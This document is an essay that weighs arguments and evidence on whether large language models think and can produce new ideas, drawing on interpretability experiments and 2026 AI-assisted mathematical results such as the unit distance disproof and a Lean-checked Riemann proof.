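- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it finish the sentence with something other than a capital.
- Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

The California swap is the best evidence. If the model had only recalled a sentence about Dallas and Austin, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should not have made it answer Sacramento. The model combined an intermediate step, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, with other knowledge, and on some definitions that is already a small piece of reasoning.

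This is a very small piece of reasoning, though, and a simple database could also look up a state and then its capital. The researchers found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path. Their tools satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose successful cases to publish, and even those explanations captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The experiment proves that an LLM can reason in steps internally, but not how often this happens or whether it works reliably over longer chains.

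The same work found that Claude can plan ahead. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", became active before the line began. When the researchers changed these features, the line ended differently. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

### Are they still models of language?

Riley's phrase "models of language" doesn't fully describe models trained with reinforcement learning. These models "explore the problem space themselves", as de Varda says, and can learn steps that nobody has written.

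Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, therefore argue that it is often factually incorrect to say that developers train LLMs only to predict the next token. They acknowledge that prediction still took up the vast majority of the data and computing power. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers the best reply on Riley's behalf. It argues that a reasoning model runs the same loop as any other LLM, with no new mechanism added, and writes out its working because training rewards it for doing so. This is correct about the architecture, but reinforcement learning changes the weights, which determine what the loop computes.

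Many of these systems also take in images. Somers describes a friend who couldn't turn on a playground sprinkler and sent ChatGPT a photograph of the pipes. It identified the system and suggested trying a yellow valve, which worked. Because part of the evidence was a photograph, "model of language" is a poor description of what the system can use. Images still don't supply everything that tacit knowledge covers, since seeing a valve doesn't teach everything that turning it does.

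Riley still prefers the simpler description of LLMs as a statistical process. In an interview with Baránek (2026) for *We Need the Friction of Existence*, he borrowed the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's comparison of LLM makers to stage magicians who go backstage and wonder whether their trick was real magic. Riley says we know exactly how the trick works, so there is no need to invoke general intelligence.

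We know how developers train LLMs but much less about what the trained networks do, which is why Anthropic's researchers needed elaborate tools to explain how a model handled a sentence about Dallas. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. Calling a model's processes statistical also doesn't rule out that they are thinking, just as calling the brain's processes electrochemical doesn't.

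### The case for thinking, and the sceptics' best case

Somers argues that when babies or LLMs compress experience into a model of the world, they are understanding it. He doesn't believe ChatGPT has an inner life, but argues that grasping what is going on is itself a kind of thinking, mostly an unconscious one. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long dismissed this sort of AI, told Somers that LLMs could be said to think "in a somewhat alien way".

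Hussain and colleagues make a weaker claim. They object to "Justaism", the habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" next-token predictors or "just" machines without saying what is missing. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. By the same logic, people would be "just next-child producers". A simple objective can produce a complicated system. They acknowledge that this argument shows only that nobody can rule out machine thought from the training objective. Riley only partly fits their description of Justaism, because he names the capacity he thinks is missing, a reasoning process separate from language, but he lacks evidence from LLMs that it is missing.

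Melanie Mitchell gives better reasons for doubt in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She accepts that chatbots are "not simply language models" and that text captures an enormous amount about the world, but she worries that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. One network classified skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside malignant lesions. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years designing controls against this kind of mistake, but AI researchers generally do not. Mitchell also points out that people seek information, act on the world and care what happens, while an LLM has no body and no drives of its own. She thinks the strange errors LLMs make suggest that their internal models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours.

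The point about wrong reasons is strong because it applies to any impressive score. It is also a reason to value experiments like the Dallas one, which examine how a model reaches its answer. The point about bodies and drives is less decisive. Having them may well explain why people learn from so much less data, but showing that nothing can reason without them requires a further argument.

Newport stresses that a deployed network is static. The same weights produce every word, and the system wants nothing, learns nothing from the conversation and does nothing between prompts. These are real differences from a person, but people with severe amnesia can reason through a problem they will not remember, so lasting learning doesn't seem necessary for thought. Newport also writes that an LLM does not plan. Anthropic's experiment with a rhyming couplet shows that he is wrong if planning means choosing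 an ending and writing towards it, but it doesn't refute him if planning means pursuing something the system wants.

### Facts and definitions

Some of this dispute is about words. Newport and Somers agree that the networks encode a good deal of understanding and have nothing like a human inner voice. They differ over how much the word "thinking" has to cover, and no experiment will settle that. The same goes for whether a system must have desires, or work as people do, to count as thinking.

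Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, suggest considering each mental state separately. They think it can be reasonable to say that an LLM knows or believes something, because it takes fairly little to count as knowing or believing, but they urge much more caution about consciousness. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also rejects the idea that a system either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. On that view, no single success or failure proves that LLMs reason as we do or that they can't reason.

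Other disagreements are factual, and researchers can test them. They can change an internal step in a model and see whether the answer changes, as they did with Texas, including on longer problems where a shortcut is less likely. They can remove the equivalent of the ruler from a test and see whether the model still scores as well. They can also check whether models trained on text and images can predict what happens to objects in situations that nobody has described. Some results could contradict Riley's claim that models do not think and others could support it, but only if he first says which kind of thinking he means.

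## Can such a model produce new ideas, as Riley denies?

Riley bases his claim that such a model cannot produce new ideas on the philosophy of science rather than on neuroscience. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until new questions and ideas no longer fit it. Richard Rorty called such frameworks vocabularies. As Riley reads Rorty, scientists and artists who become dissatisfied with a vocabulary create new metaphors, and the useful ones become common sense, "a collection of dead metaphors".

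Riley thinks an AI system could absorb a new paradigm once someone had written it down, but would never create one because it feels no dissatisfaction. He calls it a "dead-metaphor machine" that might "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways" but would do nothing more.

*The Larger Language Mistake* replies that Riley assumes what he needs to prove, because nobody has shown that creativity is more than recombining existing knowledge and drawing inferences from it. It also treats dissatisfaction as a judgement that a theory or line of reasoning has failed. A system that can reason could make that judgement without feeling discontented. A person can also supply the dissatisfaction by giving a model a problem that existing methods haven't solved.

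Both sides of the argument cite Einstein. Riley points out that Einstein conceived of relativity before any empirical evidence confirmed it. *The Larger Language Mistake* lists what Einstein drew on, including Ernst Mach's ideas about frames of reference, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and the work of Lorentz and Poincaré. The example supports Riley's case less than he thinks, because if Einstein could develop relativity without new observations, then being confined to existing knowledge does not rule out new ideas. But the list of influences doesn't prove that recombining existing knowledge is enough either, since Lorentz and Poincaré had most of the same ideas to work with and did not arrive at Einstein's theory.

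### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős started from a square grid. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all of these into unit distances. He then used numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, and reached about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs of points at distance 1, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the same would be true for any arrangement of points.

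The model found arrangements, with as many points as one likes, that have at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε greater than zero. Nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and published a shorter version. It works roughly like this:

1. Treat each grid point as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős's distances then come from the arithmetic of this number system.
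2. Replace it with larger number systems of a related kind. Their numbers form a regular lattice in a space whose number of dimensions, f, can grow without limit. Flatten part of the lattice onto the plane.
3. Choose an ordinary prime, such as 101, that splits into more and more factors in the larger systems. Combining these factors in different ways gives a huge supply of numbers of size exactly 1. Adding one of them to a point moves it exactly one unit.
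4. Take the number systems from an infinite "tower", of a type that Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build, so that the lattices do not become too sparse. There are then at most B^f points and at least half of A^f pairs, with A larger than B. The number of pairs therefore outgrows the number of points by a fixed power.

In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε refutes the conjecture.

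*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the argument, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It takes 14,831 lines and assumes only two results from the older literature. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and run without internet access, arrived at the same central construction over 15 rounds of exploration. The people running it already knew that the conjecture was false, but its success makes it less likely that the first result was a lucky accident in one company's model.

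### Was it a new idea?

Most of the parts were old. Mathematicians had already used infinite towers of number systems to design codes and pack spheres, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in this problem.

That step was hard to see. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that any other fixed number system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. Arul Shankar describes the proof as a reversal in which the model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, whereas Erdős had kept the number system fixed and brought in more primes. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic".

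W. T. Gowers suggests judging a proof by the hints an expert would need to rediscover it. Here, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin proposed a third, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need a much longer one, because it brought surprising tools into the subject. Gowers had first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He was relieved to learn otherwise, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea.

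Even so, Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". But Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample with similar effort if anyone had asked them to look for one. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

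The model did not create a new vocabulary, so by Rorty's standard Riley could call the disproof a remix. But then a remix can be good enough for the *Annals*, and most celebrated human theorems would also count as remixes, so much of the contrast between remixing and great leaps disappears.

The case counts more strongly against Riley's point about dissatisfaction. Erdős believed his conjecture, and most mathematicians followed him. Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, never considered trying to disprove it. Most of the model's written reasoning was about constructing counterexamples. In one passage, it wrote that the enormous degree of some solutions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The model departed from the accepted view, whether or not anything in it resembled dissatisfaction.

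### A proof that nobody has read

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The release set off a heated dispute about how much credit belonged to human mathematicians, as De Toffoli and Duede describe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version of the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Suppose each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count of primes up to n differs from the count this rule predicts by not much more than √n. Up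 to a million, the rule predicts about 78,600 primes, and there are 78,498.

Alpöge published a four-page summary and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading the code would take more than 13 working years. Nobody has to read it to check the proof, because a fairly simple program called a kernel tests whether every step follows from the rules. People confirm that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians announced the day after Alpöge published the proof that several such checkers had passed all of it.

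It is still unclear whether the proof contains new concepts. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The neuroscientist who blogs as Neuroskeptic (2026) reports in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that experts find the proof brilliantly creative, drawing on a huge range of ideas in unexpected ways. That sounds like very sophisticated recombination, but mathematicians can't rule out new concepts until they have worked through the proof.

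It is also hard to say how much of the proof to credit to the model. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he contributed more earlier on, and Anthropic has not released the full logs. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the unit distance result is better evidence about machine originality because, according to Gowers, people did nothing to find that solution beyond training the model and giving it the problem.

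### Frontier science and new language

The sociologist of science Harry Collins offers a possible defence of part of Riley's claim. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. His examples include chess, protein folding and mathematical problems, and he calls this kind of science "hypernormal".

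Other science is different because researchers must first agree on what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise. Collins believes people learn this kind of judgement by living and working in a community, which also creates the language for problems nobody foresaw. LLMs imitate a community's language very well but do not take part in its work.

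Collins wrote the article days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but he had already described hypernormal science in a 2023 paper, so he did not invent the distinction to explain away the new results. Neuroskeptic argues that the distinction matters in practice because Lean lets an AI system try countless approaches and discard every false step, whereas no experiment gives that kind of certainty. In biology and neuroscience, the lack of a proof almost never holds up progress. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will transform those fields.

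The boundary of a closed space is less clear than Collins suggests, though. The unit distance problem has fixed rules, but nothing in its statement points to towers of number systems. Collins also concedes that computers can make discoveries that people have not made, and even some that people cannot. Riley's essay allows for neither. Collins answers "Not yet" when asked whether machines can yet reproduce human intelligence, while Riley writes that AI will be trapped "forever".

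Mathematicians also do something like inventing a language. Gowers notes that, besides solving problems, they build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions. He guesses that AI will soon do these things at a high level, but the unit distance disproof does not show that it can, because Erdős had already asked the question.

### Does a proof have to give understanding?

De Toffoli and Duede object to the Riemann result on different grounds. They say that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share those ideas, and anyone with enough training could check a proof without trusting someone else. They argue that the large number of machine-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians rethink what they want from a proof.

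De Toffoli and Duede wrote after the Riemann announcement, and the introduction to their article presents their account as "a radical new definition" of proof, but the demand behind it is older. A year earlier, Cutts reports, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, because the purpose of a proof is to produce understanding. So De Toffoli and Duede turned an existing ideal into a stricter definition, but they did not invent the ideal to deny AI a success.

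Terence Tao values understanding just as much, but he doesn't change the definition of a proof. In a lecture in the summer of 2026, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, so that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". On this view, Claude's proof counts as a proof, but much of the work of understanding it remains.

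Even if De Toffoli and Duede are right about proof, their argument does little to support Riley, because a proof that nobody can follow might still contain many new ideas. The unit distance disproof also passes their test easily. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says the complete argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory.

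### Uneven abilities

In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell bases her case for doubt on how AI models perform. Skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but often doesn't in AI, which is why researchers speak of "jagged intelligence". She describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but in 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

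Those models are older than the ones that produced the results of 2026, so the kiwi example is weak evidence of what current models get wrong. But the newer work is uneven too. Claude's draft of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge dismissed it as "slop". The OpenAI model's disproof was valid but needlessly complicated, and Sawin found a simpler approach after reading it. Wood adds that the paper did not cite closely related earlier work.

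Failures also attract less attention than successes. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't reflect the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, says that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, some of which it solved.

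This is a good reason to distrust an unchecked proof and to doubt that skill in mathematics carries over to everything else. But it gives little reason to deny that a model can produce new ideas, since a mathematician who had one brilliant idea among a hundred bad ones would still have had a brilliant idea.

### Riley's position in 2026

Riley was sceptical of grand forecasts well before these results. When he went through Amodei's definition of powerful AI in 2024, he commented, "Wow! Powerful AI would really be something." AI has since met one part of that definition by proving unsolved mathematical theorems.

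Early in 2026 Riley published a post called "AI is not superhuman", about a paper that Yann LeCun had co-written. The paper appears to be Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. It questions whether humans are truly general, calls AGI a flawed way to describe the future of AI, and recommends specialisation. That supports Riley's doubts that abilities can be added up into a general intelligence, but not his claim about originality, because a specialised system could still make a great leap in its own field.

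Riley put the paper's argument to Mitchell in their March interview, before the unit distance result. Mitchell agreed that people are not all that general, and said that what generality they have comes more from being embedded in a society than from their individual intelligence. This is close to Collins's view of where intelligence lies, but Riley did not make this claim himself.

In October Riley published "Our minds did not evolve for AI", which included a picture of human cognition as a product of evolution. Downes thought there was probably no reason an AI could not work as the picture describes, but asked why it would, since it is the human brain that has to struggle against evolutionary limits. The same question applies to dissatisfaction, which may well be what drives people to discard a framework. A machine might discard one without being dissatisfied.

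Riley's interview with Merlin Donald appeared on November 9. Donald said that AI is "not intelligent" and that "The intelligence of AI is human intelligence". This is very close to Riley's picture of a machine that recycles what people know, but again the words are Donald's. Riley described generative AI as "largely grounded in models of human language", which is milder than saying that such systems are, at their core, models of language. His introduction doesn't mention the mathematical results, although the unit distance disproof and the Navier–Stokes solution were already public. He had sent Donald the questions a few months before the interview appeared, and Alpöge's announcement came eleven days after it.
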